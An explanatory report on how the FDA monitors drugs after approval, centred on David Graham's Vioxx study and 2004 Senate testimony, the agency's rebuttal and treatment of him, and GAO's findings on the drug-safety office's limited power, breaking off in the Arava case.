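# Internal Safety Dissent at the FDA and Drug-Safety Whistleblowers

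## How does the FDA watch for harm once a drug is on sale?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States and monitors those medicines while they are on the market. On 18 November 2004 David Graham, a doctor and epidemiologist in the FDA's own drug-safety office, told the Senate Finance Committee that the agency could not protect the country from another Vioxx and that Americans were "virtually defenseless". Merck had withdrawn Vioxx, a painkiller, seven weeks earlier because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. In his written statement, *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*, Graham estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 139,000 heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths.

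About 20 million people had reportedly taken Vioxx, according to the Senate Finance Committee's hearing record, *FDA, Merck, and Vioxx* (2005). Merck's application for approval had relied on data from about 5,000. Nearly every new drug is taken by far more people after approval than before it, so the FDA has to keep watching for harm.

### What approval trials miss

A company that wants to sell a drug must first show the FDA that it is safe and effective. "Safe" means that the known benefits outweigh the known risks for the intended patients. Sandra Kweder, then deputy director of the FDA office that approves drugs, gave a hypothetical example at a March 2005 hearing, printed as the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions' *FDA's Drug Approval Process* (2005). A risk of liver failure might be acceptable in a drug that kept stroke patients alive, but not in a pill for tension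 headaches, which go away on their own.

The evidence comes from trials in three phases. Phase I looks for a tolerable dose and for common, immediate side effects, often in healthy volunteers. Phase II usually involves several hundred patients with the disease, and Phase III involves more. Even so, the totals are modest. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the investigative arm of Congress, reviewed the whole system after the Vioxx hearing. According to GAO's *Drug Safety* (2006), the FDA then recommended 1,500 patients in all for a long-term treatment of a condition that does not threaten life, of whom 300 to 600 should take the drug for six months and 100 for a year.

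Trials of that size can miss both rare harms and increases in common illnesses. Suppose a drug destroys the liver of one patient in 10,000. The chance of seeing at least one case among *n* patients is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ, which is about 14% for 1,500 patients. Among a million users, there would be about 100 cases. If 1% of patients have a heart attack each year without the drug and the drug doubles that rate, a six-month trial with 1,000 patients in each group would produce roughly ten heart attacks on the drug and five off it, a difference that chance alone could easily produce.

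Trials before approval can miss harms that develop slowly, because few patients take the drug for long. In the trial that led Merck to withdraw Vioxx, the extra risk compared with a placebo appeared only after 18 months of treatment. Kweder told the Senate Finance Committee that 5,000 patients was a large number for any new drug. She said her colleagues had searched those data closely for heart problems, which laboratory results had hinted at, and had found none. Graham disputed that the early record was so clean, citing a Merck trial from before approval in which heart attacks increased nearly sevenfold.

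Trial patients also resemble one another more than the patients who later take the drug, many of whom have other illnesses or take other medicines. Doctors may also prescribe the drug in ways that nobody tested. GAO's *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times* (2002) describes two examples from the 1990s. The antihistamine Seldane was dangerous to the heart when patients combined it with certain other drugs, which they did despite a label warning against it. The FDA had approved the appetite suppressant Pondimin for short-term use, but doctors increasingly prescribed it with a second drug for long-term weight loss. This combination, known as "fen-phen", turned out to damage heart valves.

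These problems persist. Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026), in *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, counted how many people had received each of 498 new medicines before the European Union approved them between 2011 and 2023. The median was 1,787 for ordinary medicines and 333 for those for rare diseases. For all medicines together, the yearly median fell from about 1,900 in 2011 to below 900 in most years from 2017. Among ordinary medicines for chronic conditions, only 54% demonstrably met the international guideline for the number of people treated for six months. The true share is probably higher, because the public documents gave no six-month figure for more than a third of these medicines.

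The FDA often revises its view of a drug after approval. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs that the agency approved between 2011 and 2020 through a faster route for serious diseases. The FDA later took safety action on 36 of them, usually by adding a new warning, and the first action came within 2.2 years for half of those drugs. The most severe warnings, called boxed warnings, can take longer. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a systematic review, cites an earlier study in which only half of all new boxed warnings came within seven years of a drug's launch.

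### Three kinds of later evidence

An **adverse event report** records that a patient suffered harm while taking a drug, whether or not the drug caused it. Companies have 15 days after learning of a serious event to report it if the drug's label does not mention it. They must report other events quarterly for three years and annually after that. Doctors and patients can report events voluntarily through MedWatch. By 2005 the FDA was receiving about 400,000 reports a year. It has replaced its database of these reports twice, in 2012 and on 11 March 2026, when it launched AEMS.

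Reports are most useful for harms that rarely happen without a drug, such as sudden liver failure. They cannot show how often a harm occurs, because many cases go unreported. FDA staff instead divide the number of reports by a measure of use, such as the number of prescriptions, and compare this "reporting rate" with the rate for similar drugs. In 2004, they found that the risk of severe skin reactions with Bextra, a painkiller related to Vioxx, was 8 to 13 times that of similar drugs. The method is much weaker for common illnesses. When safety staff reviewed the Vioxx reports in 2001, they concluded that they could not link the drug to heart attacks, because arthritis patients tend to be old and many would have had heart attacks anyway.

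An **observational study** compares patients in ordinary care without assigning their treatment, often using a health insurer's records. It can include far more people than a trial, including the old and the sick, and can estimate how often a harm occurs. But it cannot rule out that the people who took a drug already differed from those who did not. Hormone replacement therapy is the standard example. Observational studies had suggested that it was good for women's health, but a large trial in 2002 suggested the opposite. Women who chose the hormones had tended to be healthier and better educated than those who did not.

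Observational studies can also show whether a warning works. In 1998 the FDA expanded the warnings on Propulsid, a heartburn drug that could disturb heart rhythm, and its maker wrote to 800,000 health professionals about the change. Researchers then checked the records of two managed-care organisations and a state Medicaid programme (public insurance for people on low incomes). They found no significant fall in the share of users who should never have received the drug. GAO found that the FDA spent less than $1 million a year on all such work with outside researchers between 2002 and 2005.

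A **further clinical trial** assigns patients to treatments at random, so it can show that the drug itself caused a difference. But a long-term safety trial took years and cost an estimated $3 million to $7 million in the mid-2000s, and the FDA had neither the money nor the facilities to run one. It therefore depended on companies, which usually had their own reasons for running a trial. Merck tested Vioxx against an older painkiller, naproxen, in about 8,000 patients because it wanted to advertise a lower risk of stomach bleeding. The trial, VIGOR, produced the first clinical sign of heart risk that the FDA acknowledged. Companies also promised the FDA that they would run studies after approval, but by one estimate they completed 24% of these studies between 1991 and 2003.

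### Who does the watching

The FDA's Center for Drug Evaluation and Research (CDER), here called the drug centre, both approves drugs and monitors them afterwards. Two of its offices matter most for safety after approval.

In 2005, the Office of New Drugs had 715 staff in 17 review divisions, each covering a medical field such as oncology or dermatology. The doctors who led the office decided whether to approve a drug and what to do if it appeared to cause harm once it was on sale.

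The drug-safety office had 106 staff. Its safety evaluators, mostly pharmacists, read the adverse event reports, and its epidemiologists, who study disease across whole populations, estimated how large a risk might be. They reported their findings to the new-drug office in documents called consults. The division that did most of this work completed about 600 consults in fiscal year 2004, 71% of them at the new-drug office's request. The drug-safety office could only recommend action.

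The FDA created the Office of Drug Safety in 2002 by merging its Office of Postmarketing Drug Risk Assessment with MedWatch and with staff who worked on information for patients. It later became the Office of Surveillance and Epidemiology. The FDA staff manual *Office of Surveillance and Epidemiology* (2018) lists divisions for drug monitoring, epidemiology, medication errors and risk management.

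Drug companies pay for much of the drug centre's work. Under a 1992 law, they pay **user fees** when they apply for approval, and every year for their factories and for products that have no generic competitor. In return, the FDA accepts target dates for its reviews. By 2002 it had agreed to finish 90% of standard reviews within ten months. Fees rose from 7% of spending on drug reviews in 1993 to nearly half in 2001, and the median approval time for standard drugs fell from 27 months to 14. The FDA could not spend fee money on monitoring drugs already on sale until 2002, when the renewed law set aside about $71 million for it over five years. It is disputed whether the target dates led to worse decisions.

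The FDA also gets advice from **advisory committees**, panels of independent experts and consumer representatives who discuss drugs and make non-binding recommendations. In 2005 it had 16 for human drugs. Most covered a medical field, and the new-drug office set their agendas. One, founded in 2002, covered drug safety in general, and the drug-safety office set its agenda. In February 2005, two committees meeting jointly recommended that Bextra stay on the market, but a few months later the FDA asked the company to withdraw it, partly because of the skin reactions.

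### What the FDA could do about a dangerous drug

The agency had a range of responses, and its legal power was uneven across them.

| Action | Effect | The FDA's position before 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Public health advisory | Warns doctors and patients directly | Could issue one itself |
| Label change | Adds a side effect, precaution or warning to the prescribing information | Had to negotiate the wording with the company |
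| Boxed warning | Puts a risk of serious injury or death in a prominent box on the label, and rules out brief "reminder" advertisements | Had to negotiate |
| Restricted distribution | Limits who may prescribe or receive the drug | Could usually only ask |
| Withdrawal | Ends sales | Could order it after offering a hearing; could suspend sales at once only for an "imminent hazard" |

When deciding how to respond to a drug's danger, the FDA also weighed how serious the disease was and what else patients could take. The diabetes drug Rezulin stayed on sale despite deaths from liver failure until newer drugs with similar benefits had arrived, according to GAO. The antibiotic Raxar left the market after relatively few reports of harm because doctors had plenty of alternatives.

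The FDA had used its strongest power, suspending a drug as an imminent hazard, only once, when it removed the diabetes drug phenformin in 1977. Companies themselves made all ten safety withdrawals between 2000 and early 2006, though some were not fully voluntary. Merck acted on the results of its own trial, but Bextra's maker acted at the FDA's request. Kweder told senators that once the FDA says publicly that a drug should go, "the handwriting is on the wall."

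Milder measures could be harder to get, because a company had less to lose by arguing. The FDA could order a new study of a drug already on sale only in narrow circumstances, chiefly to work out its proper use in children, though for some drugs it could also make later studies a condition of approval. It could not dictate a label's wording. An advisory committee discussed the VIGOR results in February 2001, but the Vioxx label did not mention the heart risk until April 2002. KFF Health News' *FDA Asks Congress for More Authority Over Prescription Drug Warning Labels* reported Kweder's explanation that Merck had rejected several of the FDA's proposals and the FDA had rejected many of Merck's.

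That explains the delay in changing the label better than the delay in warning the public. The FDA could have issued a public health advisory without Merck's consent, and Kweder said that posting the trial results on a web page would have alerted the public well before the label changed. She said most label negotiations went quickly, but she thought a stronger power to require changes would help. Psychiatric News' *FDA Officials Divided Over Need for Policy Change* reported that two days later Janet Woodcock, who outranked her, told the same committee that the agency needed no new legislation. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA the power to require label changes.

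## What did David Graham find about Vioxx, and what did he tell the Senate?

Graham had spent 20 years on drug safety at the FDA and was associate director for science in the drug-safety office. He began to worry about Vioxx when Merck published the VIGOR trial in November 2000. Patients on Vioxx in that trial had five times as many heart attacks as patients on naproxen. Graham reasoned that millions of people would take the drug and heart attacks were already common, so even a small increase in risk could harm tens of thousands.

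VIGOR left two questions open. It had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Vioxx caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. It also tested Vioxx only at 50 mg a day, although Graham estimated that 80% to 85% of ordinary use was at lower doses.

### The Kaiser study

In 2001 Graham began discussing a study with Kaiser Permanente, a health organisation that insured and treated more than 6 million people in California. The FDA partly funded the work, which took nearly three years.

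The researchers started with 1,394,764 adults who had filled a prescription for an anti-inflammatory painkiller between 1999 and 2001. Only 26,748 had received Vioxx. Among the whole group, they found 8,143 people who had gone to hospital with a heart attack or died suddenly of heart disease. For each case, they randomly chose up to four controls, people of the same age, sex and region who had not had such an event by the date the case did. They then checked which painkiller, if any, each person was taking on that date. Epidemiologists call this a nested case-control study. If a drug does not affect the risk of these events, about the same share of cases and controls should be taking it.

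The researchers mainly compared Vioxx with Celebrex, which most Vioxx patients would probably have taken instead. Ten cases and eight controls were taking more than 25 mg of Vioxx a day, while 126 cases and 491 controls were taking Celebrex. Dividing 10/8 by 126/491 gives a crude ratio of about 4.9, which fell to about 3.6 after the researchers adjusted for earlier heart disease, other medicines and hospital care.

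| Vioxx dose and comparison | Relative risk Graham gave the Senate, November 2004 | Relative risk in The Lancet, January 2005 | 95% confidence interval (The Lancet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 25 mg, against Celebrex | 3.7 | 3.58 | 1.27 to 10.11 |
| 25 mg or less, against Celebrex | 1.5 | 1.47 | 0.99 to 2.17 |
| Over 25 mg, against past painkiller use | not given | 3.00 | 1.09 to 8.31 |
| 25 mg or less, against past painkiller use | not given | 1.23 | 0.89 to 1.71 |

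Pink Sheet's *FDA/Kaiser Study Revises Cardiovascular Risk For Merck's Vioxx* reported that the figures changed between the two versions because the researchers had misapplied their own entry rules. They removed 56 ineligible cases and 1,300 ineligible controls. The results comparing Vioxx with Celebrex barely changed.

The evidence was much stronger for the high dose than for the standard dose. The high-dose estimate is imprecise because it is based on 18 people, but its whole range lies above 1, the value that would mean no extra risk. The range for the standard dose just includes 1. The standard-dose estimate also depended heavily on the adjustment, which raised the ratio from only 1.17 because the Celebrex patients had more heart disease to begin with.

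Kaiser's records did not cover some important risk factors, including smoking, family history and low-dose aspirin use, so the researchers telephoned a random sample of the controls to ask about them. Among the 817 who answered, users of the different painkillers did not differ significantly on these factors. The study compared Vioxx with Celebrex, but in December 2004 the US National Cancer Institute halted a trial in which high doses of Celebrex had more than doubled the risk of heart attack and stroke. If ordinary doses also carried some risk, the comparison would have made Vioxx look safer than it was.

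The result for naproxen was clearer. People taking it had 1.14 times the risk of people who had stopped taking painkillers at least two months earlier, so the study showed no sign of the protection that might have explained VIGOR's results.

### The poster and the "scientific rumor"

On 11 August 2004 Graham gave his supervisors a draft poster for a conference in Bordeaux later that month. It concluded that doctors should not prescribe high-dose Vioxx and patients should not take it. Graham described the new-drug office's reaction as "explosive". According to him, its director wrote that the conclusion should change because the FDA was "not contemplating" such a warning. A manager in Graham's own office recommended barring him from presenting the poster.

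Graham told the Senate Finance Committee that he softened the wording because he thought the data would otherwise never "see the light of day". He was afraid the change would compromise his message, so he first called four colleagues around the country to compare the two versions.

Kweder, the new-drug office's deputy director, gave the committee a different account. Scientists in both offices had asked about the study's design and statistics, which the poster did not explain. The drug's label already advised against taking the high dose for more than five days, and in their view the data did not show that the high dose should never be used. She wrote that Graham had revised his conclusions "voluntarily". The scientific objection was fair, since a risk from long use does not by itself rule out use for a few days. But the reason Graham attributed to the office's director concerned the agency's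 existing position, not the strength of the evidence.

Graham presented the poster on 23 and 24 August, with a disclaimer that some of its conclusions were the authors' own. That month, the FDA approved Vioxx for children with rheumatoid arthritis. When he returned, his supervisors asked for a full report within two weeks, and he asked to have until 30 September.

On 22 September he met two of his supervisors and three people from the new-drug office. By his account, they spent an hour criticising him for not having the report ready, although they knew when it was due. The head of the office that had reviewed Vioxx asked why he had even thought of studying heart attacks, since the FDA had already changed the label. A manager from the drug-safety office called the study "a scientific rumor". California Healthline's *FDA Officials Delayed, Discounted Study on Safety Risks of Vioxx* quotes an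 email in which Graham attributed the phrase to Anne Trontell, one of his supervisors.

Graham's managers had seen a poster but no full report, which may explain the phrase. Their question about why he had studied heart attacks at all is harder to explain, because the FDA had helped pay for the study and Kweder later cited it to the Senate as part of the agency's response to VIGOR.

Eight days after the meeting, Merck withdrew Vioxx because of its own trial, in which 45 patients on the standard dose of 25 mg a day and 25 on placebo had suffered heart attacks, strokes or similar events. Merck's chief executive told the committee that Graham's study had played no part in the decision. The trial nevertheless supported Graham on the standard dose, where his own evidence was weakest.

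Graham submitted his draft report on the day of the withdrawal. The dispute became public in October, when Charles Grassley, the committee's chairman, accused the FDA of challenging its own expert instead of protecting the public. Steven Galson, the acting director of the drug centre, called the accusations "baloney", according to KFF Health News' *FDA Silenced Expert on Safety Warnings for Vioxx, Sen. Grassley Says*. He said the study was going through the same review as any other research on a major safety question. But David Campen, a co-author from Kaiser, described emails within the FDA as "an effort to delay publication", according to KFF Health News' *FDA Researcher Says Supervisors Delayed Vioxx Study That Found Cardiovascular Risks*.

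### How many people did Vioxx harm?

The FDA posted Graham's report on its website on 2 November, after *The Wall Street Journal* had published parts of it. In it, Graham estimated that Vioxx had caused 27,785 heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths between 1999 and 2003. Sixteen days later he told the Senate that this figure was "extremely conservative" and that 88,000 to 139,000 was more realistic. He compared the higher range to the crash of two to four airliners every week for five years.

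Nobody could count these cases one by one, so the only way to reach a total is to calculate the number of **excess cases**, those beyond what would have happened without the drug:

excess cases = users × baseline rate × (relative risk − 1)

Here "users" are counted in years of treatment, so two people who each take the drug for six months count as one user. The baseline rate is the number of heart attacks expected per year without the drug. Subtracting one from the relative risk removes those expected cases and leaves only the extra ones.

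The Lancet paper gave the figures behind the higher estimate. American pharmacies dispensed 106.7 million Vioxx prescriptions between 1999 and September 2004, 17.6% of them for the high dose. The published totals imply about 25 days of treatment per prescription, or 7.3 million years in all. Graham's team took the relative risks from Merck's trials, using 5 for the high dose, from VIGOR, and 2 for the standard dose, from the trial that ended the drug's sale. For the baseline, it used two rates from earlier studies of painkiller users, 7.9 and 12.4 heart attacks per 1,000 people per year.

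| | Standard dose | High dose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of treatment | 6.0 million | 1.3 million | 7.3 million |
| Relative risk minus one | 1 | 4 | |
| Excess cases at 7.9 per 1,000 | 47,500 | 40,600 | about 88,000 |
| Excess cases at 12.4 per 1,000 | 74,600 | 63,700 | about 138,000 |

The lower and upper figures therefore differ only because they use different baseline rates. The lower rate came from a trial of Celebrex and the higher one from patients in Tennessee's Medicaid programme.

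The 88,000 estimate is higher than the earlier 28,000 mainly because it uses higher relative risks. Replacing its figures of 2 and 5 with the Kaiser results, 1.5 and 3.7, cuts the total to about 51,000. The earlier estimate also covered a shorter period, with 92.8 million prescriptions, according to *FDA Memo Indicates Vioxx Might Have Contributed to About 27K Heart Attacks* (2004), an article republished by PNHP, a doctors' campaign group. Adjusting for this lowers the total to about 44,000, if the length of treatment and the share of high-dose prescriptions were the same. A baseline rate of 4.9 per 1,000 instead of 7.9 would account for the rest of the gap. This is plausible, because the rate across Kaiser's whole group of painkiller users was only 3.5.

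The trial figures also have weaknesses. VIGOR compared Vioxx with naproxen, so any protective effect of naproxen would inflate the relative risk of 5. Bruce Psaty, an epidemiologist at the University of Washington who testified beside Graham, calculated that Vioxx would still carry about 3.8 times the risk even if naproxen were as protective as aspirin. Using that figure reduces the lower estimate only from 88,000 to about 76,000.

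The standard dose matters more. The calculation assumes that a patient's risk doubled from the first day of treatment, but in Merck's trial the difference from placebo became clear only after 18 months. If the drug did no harm before then, the standard-dose total would be much lower, because many patients took Vioxx for less time than that. Graham's team replied that the trial was too small to reveal an earlier difference. In the Kaiser data, patients on the standard dose who had a heart attack or died suddenly had been taking the drug for 113 days on average, which is consistent with an early risk but does not prove one.

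Graham also told the senators that 30% to 40% of the people affected had probably died, or roughly 26,000 to 56,000 people. Kweder objected that "these are not real deaths" but came from a mathematical model. She correctly pointed out that deaths in VIGOR were equal in the two groups, but the trial was too small to show whether Vioxx increased deaths. Psaty estimated that Vioxx caused six extra heart attacks for every 1,000 patients treated for a year, about a quarter of them fatal. Some 4,000 patients took Vioxx in the trial for an average of eight months, so that rate implies only about four extra deaths, too few to distinguish from chance.

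The estimates support a total in the tens of thousands, provided the standard dose did some harm early in treatment. They cannot show whether the total was closer to 28,000 or 139,000.

### Three charges against the drug centre

Graham told the senators that Vioxx was a symptom of wider faults in the drug centre, and he sorted these into three groups.

Graham first criticized the FDA's structure. The new-drug office both approved drugs and dealt with harms found later, so its officials had to judge their own earlier decisions, and the safety staff first had to persuade them that a problem existed. Graham said that reviewers treated a drug they had approved like their own child and were often the greatest obstacle to dealing with its risks. He said the second-greatest obstacle was the managers of his own office, who saw their job as pleasing the new-drug office. As an example, he cited a public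 meeting about Lotronex, a drug for irritable bowel syndrome. A colleague from the drug-safety office had told him that the day before the meeting, a director from the new-drug office came to her room and removed material from her talk.

Graham's second charge was that the drug centre's culture treated safety after approval as an afterthought and the drug industry as its client. He said the centre trusted only randomised trials, so it discounted the observational studies his office relied on. He also said that managers had treated his colleague Andrew Mosholder similarly over antidepressants for children.

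Graham's third point was about **scientific standards**. He said that the drug centre presumed a drug safe until someone showed with 95% certainty that it was unsafe.

Under questioning, Graham said that the new-drug office did "a remarkably good job" and that most of the drugs it approved were remarkably safe. He was concerned about the few each year that were not, and he named five drugs already on sale that he thought needed close scrutiny. He wanted a separate safety office with its own powers, and both of the outside doctors who testified with him agreed.

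These charges were broader than his evidence. The Kaiser study could show that Vioxx was dangerous, but not that the drug centre routinely ignored danger. He based his claim about the centre on his own experience and on what colleagues had told him.

### The FDA's reply

Kweder, who spoke for the agency at the hearing, argued that it had investigated the heart risk since VIGOR and had lacked good evidence of harm at ordinary doses until September 2004. The FDA had taken the VIGOR results to outside experts and then looked for the same harm in other trials. Two trials of whether Vioxx could prevent Alzheimer's disease in elderly patients had shown no extra heart risk compared with placebo. A three-month trial in about 6,000 arthritis patients had used a lower dose than VIGOR and recorded very few heart problems. Merck's last trial was the first to show a difference in heart risk from placebo,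 and she credited "FDA's vigilance" in requiring such long-term studies.

She also questioned how much Graham had added. She said the Kaiser study confirmed what VIGOR had already shown about the high dose, and that the risk at the standard dose was similar to that of two older painkillers, naproxen and diclofenac. The published figures support her. The relative risk compared with past users of painkillers was 1.23 for standard-dose Vioxx, 1.14 for naproxen and 1.60 for diclofenac, and the increases for Vioxx and diclofenac could have been due to chance.

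Kweder said that Vioxx was the only drug of its kind with a proven advantage for the stomach. Psaty calculated that treating 1,000 patients like those in VIGOR for a year would prevent 24 stomach or bowel complications, about eight of them serious, but cause six extra heart attacks. He thought this a poor exchange for many patients, because most people recover fully from stomach bleeding. VIGOR had also excluded patients with recent heart disease, while in one later study 42% of Vioxx users had a history of heart disease.

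This is a serious defence of leaving the standard dose on sale before September 2004, but it is weaker on two points. First, Senator John Breaux noted that the FDA had never required a trial designed to test the heart risk, and the trial that settled the matter was about preventing bowel growths. Kweder answered that a heart attack is hard to miss in any trial. Second, the results of VIGOR and the Kaiser study agreed on the high dose, and Graham said that the new label had done nothing to reduce its use.

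Kweder rejected the charge that her office dominated the safety staff, saying "that is not the FDA I know." She said that disagreement was part of science and that the agency was about to set up a formal procedure for handling it. When Senator Max Baucus pressed her for a personal view, she said she had no objection to an independent drug-safety office.

The FDA also attacked Graham's conduct. On the evening before the hearing, Lester Crawford, who was running the agency, issued comments that news reports summarized as calling Graham a "maverick" who did not follow its rules. FDA staff needed their managers' clearance before publishing, and Graham had sent his paper to The Lancet without it. Kweder added that Graham had submitted a summary of his findings to a second conference in May 2004, and that his supervisor had learned of his part in it only in September.

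Graham replied that the rules on publishing were ambiguous. One policy gave managers two weeks to respond, and another let an author go ahead with a disclaimer if managers had not cleared the work. He had asked repeatedly whether anything prevented him from submitting. He said he was told that the drug centre's chief lawyer could only ask him to hold off, which he took as permission. He had gone ahead without clearance, as the FDA said, but it is less clear that he broke a rule. Grassley added that Crawford had met Graham on 9 November, acknowledged a "culture problem" at the agency and asked him to consider helping to improve its drug-safety programme.

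Senator Orrin Hatch raised a possible conflict of interest. Wayne Ray of Vanderbilt University, a co-author of the study, had been a paid consultant to Pfizer, which made Celebrex, and to lawyers suing over Vioxx. Graham said he had not known of the Pfizer work when he invited Ray to join, and that the study had safeguards against bias. The Lancet paper disclosed both connections.

### What happened to Graham

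In October 2004 Graham asked the Government Accountability Project for advice. This private organisation gives legal help to whistleblowers and is unrelated to the congressional investigators at GAO. He was worried that his supervisors opposed publishing the study, according to California Healthline's *FDA Researcher Who Raised Concerns About Vioxx, Other Medications Feared Losing Job*.

Soon afterwards, the organisation received anonymous calls from FDA telephone numbers accusing Graham of scientific misconduct. Its legal director, Tom Devine, said his staff had checked the accusations and that they "flunked the laugh test", KFF Health News reported in *FDA Responds to JAMA Studies on Cholesterol Drug Baycol, Reviews Records*. Graham told Multinational Monitor that managers had also contacted Grassley's office and called him a liar, a cheat and a bully.

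According to BMJ (2004), the FDA responded to reports of the calls on 26 November, admitting that a senior manager had contacted the organisation but saying it had not known beforehand. It would not name the manager, citing the employee's right to privacy. Devine said that more than one manager had called him and that the agency was "fudging" on whether anyone had planned it. Grassley asked for an investigation by the inspector general, who looks into misconduct within the government.

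Galson, the head of the FDA's drug centre, personally contacted The Lancet's editor, Richard Horton, shortly before the hearing. His message mentioned an internal FDA report with allegations that Graham might have manipulated data, according to GMWatch's *FDA suppressed safety study* (2004), a repost of a news article that drew on emails printed in *USA Today*. Horton called the intervention "very unusual indeed" and wrote that it seemed intended to delay or stop research of serious public interest. The FDA declined to answer the BMJ's questions about Graham beyond its prepared statement.

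Mother Jones, in a later profile of Graham, reported that the suspicion of false data proved baseless, though a manager who suspects false data has good reason to alert a journal. The published paper corrected the error in applying the entry rules, but that error was not data manipulation, and correcting it hardly changed the results.

Galson also attacked Graham's work in public, calling the estimates of deaths and injuries "irresponsible" and "junk science", according to KFF Health News' *FDA Allows Research on Painkiller Vioxx by Graham To Be Published*. The estimates were open to criticism because the totals depended heavily on assumptions, but "junk" was a poor description of a standard calculation that used the results of randomised trials, the kind of evidence the FDA itself preferred.

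Graham expected his managers to move him to another job within days of the hearing, and Devine spoke of his "exile". The FDA said it did not condone any retaliation. A drug-safety colleague told the BMJ anonymously that either Graham or the management would have to go.

Graham stayed at the FDA. The agency dropped its objection to the paper, and The Lancet published it online on 25 January 2005. The paper included the estimate that Galson had dismissed, now rounded to between 88,000 and 140,000 cases, and still listed the drug-safety office as Graham's workplace. He kept writing about the heart risks of painkillers. In a later commentary reported by Patient Care, he advised doctors treating chronic pain to choose naproxen, with a second drug to protect the stomach if needed.

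## Why could the drug-safety office be overruled?

After the Vioxx hearing, Grassley and Joe Barton, a House committee chairman, asked GAO to examine how the FDA made decisions about drugs already on sale. Between December 2004 and March 2006, GAO reviewed FDA policies and internal records and interviewed staff from both offices, former officials and outside experts. It also traced the history of four drugs: Arava, Baycol, Bextra and Propulsid. GAO concluded that the FDA had no clear and effective process for these decisions.

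GAO warned that its four cases cannot show how the FDA handled other drugs. The auditors did not judge whose science was right or examine the new-drug office's own meetings, and they could not fill gaps where no documents existed. Their report is strong evidence of who held which powers, but weaker evidence of how often officials used them badly.

### The approving office had the last word

The new-drug office decided whether a drug it had approved was now too dangerous to sell. Graham called this "an inherent conflict of interest" in his written testimony. Baucus raised the same point with Kweder, according to the Senate Finance Committee's record. She replied that she hoped the Institute of Medicine, a scientific body that advises the government, would look into such questions, and that she personally thought the system worked very well.

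GAO confirmed that the officials who decided how to respond to safety concerns about a drug also had a reason to doubt those concerns. It did not test whether this arrangement biased anyone's judgement.

### The safety office could only advise

The drug-safety office could not order a label change or begin a withdrawal itself. When its safety staff finished a consult, their division director either signed it or explained any disagreement in a memo. The consult then went to the new-drug office, where the review division weighed its findings against the drug's benefits and the available alternatives. If the review division disagreed, it could ask for more analysis, consult an advisory committee or make no change.

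The drug-safety office also ranked lower than the new-drug office. It was part of a larger office for epidemiology and statistics, whose director had the same rank as the new-drug office's director. The head of drug safety therefore had an extra superior to persuade before a dispute reached the head of the drug centre.

The FDA objected when GAO called the safety office a "consultant" to the new-drug office, and said that the drug centre considered the two offices equal partners. GAO kept the word because only the new-drug office could make decisions and both offices called the safety reports "consults".

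The FDA had no policy on whether safety staff should recommend action. Older consults mostly summarised adverse event reports, while newer ones contained more analysis and often proposed a label change or a withdrawal. Graham told the senators that his managers tried to make staff remove such proposals, because a written recommendation forced the new-drug office either to act or to explain why it had not. He gave the example of Meridia, a weight-loss drug that most patients stopped taking within a month because of its side effects. He said managers made his team delete its conclusion that this left no good reason to keep selling the drug. GAO found confusion about who should make recommendations, but the claim about deletions rests only on Graham's testimony.

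### A small office with changing leaders

| | New-drug office | Drug-safety office |
|---|---|---|
| Staff, fiscal year 2005 | 715 | 106 |
| Spending, fiscal year 2005 | $110.6 million | $26.9 million |
| Part of spending from user fees | $57.2 million | $7.6 million |
| Evidence it mainly used on drugs already on sale | Clinical trials, alongside adverse event reports and consults | Adverse event reports and observational studies |
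| Power over drugs already on sale | Decided | Advised |

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the imbalance, because the new-drug office also reviewed every new-drug application. The FDA estimated that this office spent 51% of its time on safety, before and after approval. That equals the work of about 365 people, more than three times the drug-safety office's entire staff. The new-drug office therefore gave safety considerable attention, but it could also bring many more experts to a dispute.

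The safety division that wrote most of the consults had 47 staff and produced about 600 in fiscal year 2004, or roughly 13 per person. It chose the subject of only 7% of them, a share that had been falling. The new-drug office requested most of them, and 22% were requested by other parts of the FDA, other government agencies and foreign health bodies. Staff who spend most of their time answering requests have less time to look for harms that nobody has asked about. Some also complained that the new-drug office did not always explain what it most wanted to know. They could still start work themselves, as Graham did with the Kaiser study.

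The safety office and its predecessors had eight directors in ten years, four of them acting. From October 2003 to January 2005, which included the Vioxx withdrawal and the Senate hearing, the head of the larger office above it also ran the safety office. Disputes about drugs could last for years, so a new director often had to learn about them midway. The head of the drug centre agreed with staff that the lack of consistent leadership had harmed the office's work and morale.

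### No criteria and no record

The FDA had no criteria for deciding which risks called for a label change, a boxed warning or a withdrawal. Officials told GAO that the decision often depended on the judgement of whoever was reviewing the data. Two internal reviews in 2000, of Propulsid and the diabetes drug Rezulin, had already recommended a more consistent approach. Without criteria, safety staff could not show that a drug had crossed a set threshold, so they had to argue in each dispute about how much risk was acceptable. In 2007 GAO told a House subcommittee that the lack of criteria had probably contributed to the disagreements.

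The drug-safety office also kept no record of what happened to its advice. Its database listed each consult's type and who wrote it, but not whether it included recommendations or whether the new-drug office had acted on them. When GAO asked for a summary of the recommendations from 2004, the office could not produce one. Several staff said consults fell into a "black hole". The new-drug office's director conceded that his staff probably did not "close the loop" by explaining why they had rejected advice.

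Unless managers can track recommendations, they cannot press for answers to those still pending or notice if one review division rejects far more advice than the others. The FDA began building a tracking system in 2007, according to GAO.

### Arava: who could address the committee

The FDA approved Arava, a drug for rheumatoid arthritis, in 1998, knowing that it could affect the liver. In March 2001, a safety evaluator doing routine checks found 11 reports of liver failure or fatal hepatitis and recommended that the label mention deaths. The new-drug office declined. It doubted that Arava had caused these cases and thought the existing label was adequate.

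A year later Public Citizen, a consumer group, petitioned the FDA to ban Arava, and the new-drug office asked for a safety review. The safety staff concluded that the drug's risks greatly exceeded its benefits and recommended withdrawing it. They argued that label changes and regular liver tests had failed to control similar risks with other drugs. The director of the review division responded that recommending action was his office's job.

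The new-drug office convened a panel of senior staff, including managers from both offices, to vote on whether Arava had caused 16 American cases of acute liver failure. A majority thought Arava the likely cause in only two. The new-drug office also hired outside consultants, including two liver specialists, who found no definite cases but some possible ones. The drug-safety office was divided. Its director rejected the recommendation to withdraw Arava, but the division director one level down supported it. A second safety evaluator, who had not worked on the first review, studied 13 foreign cases and found a possible link.

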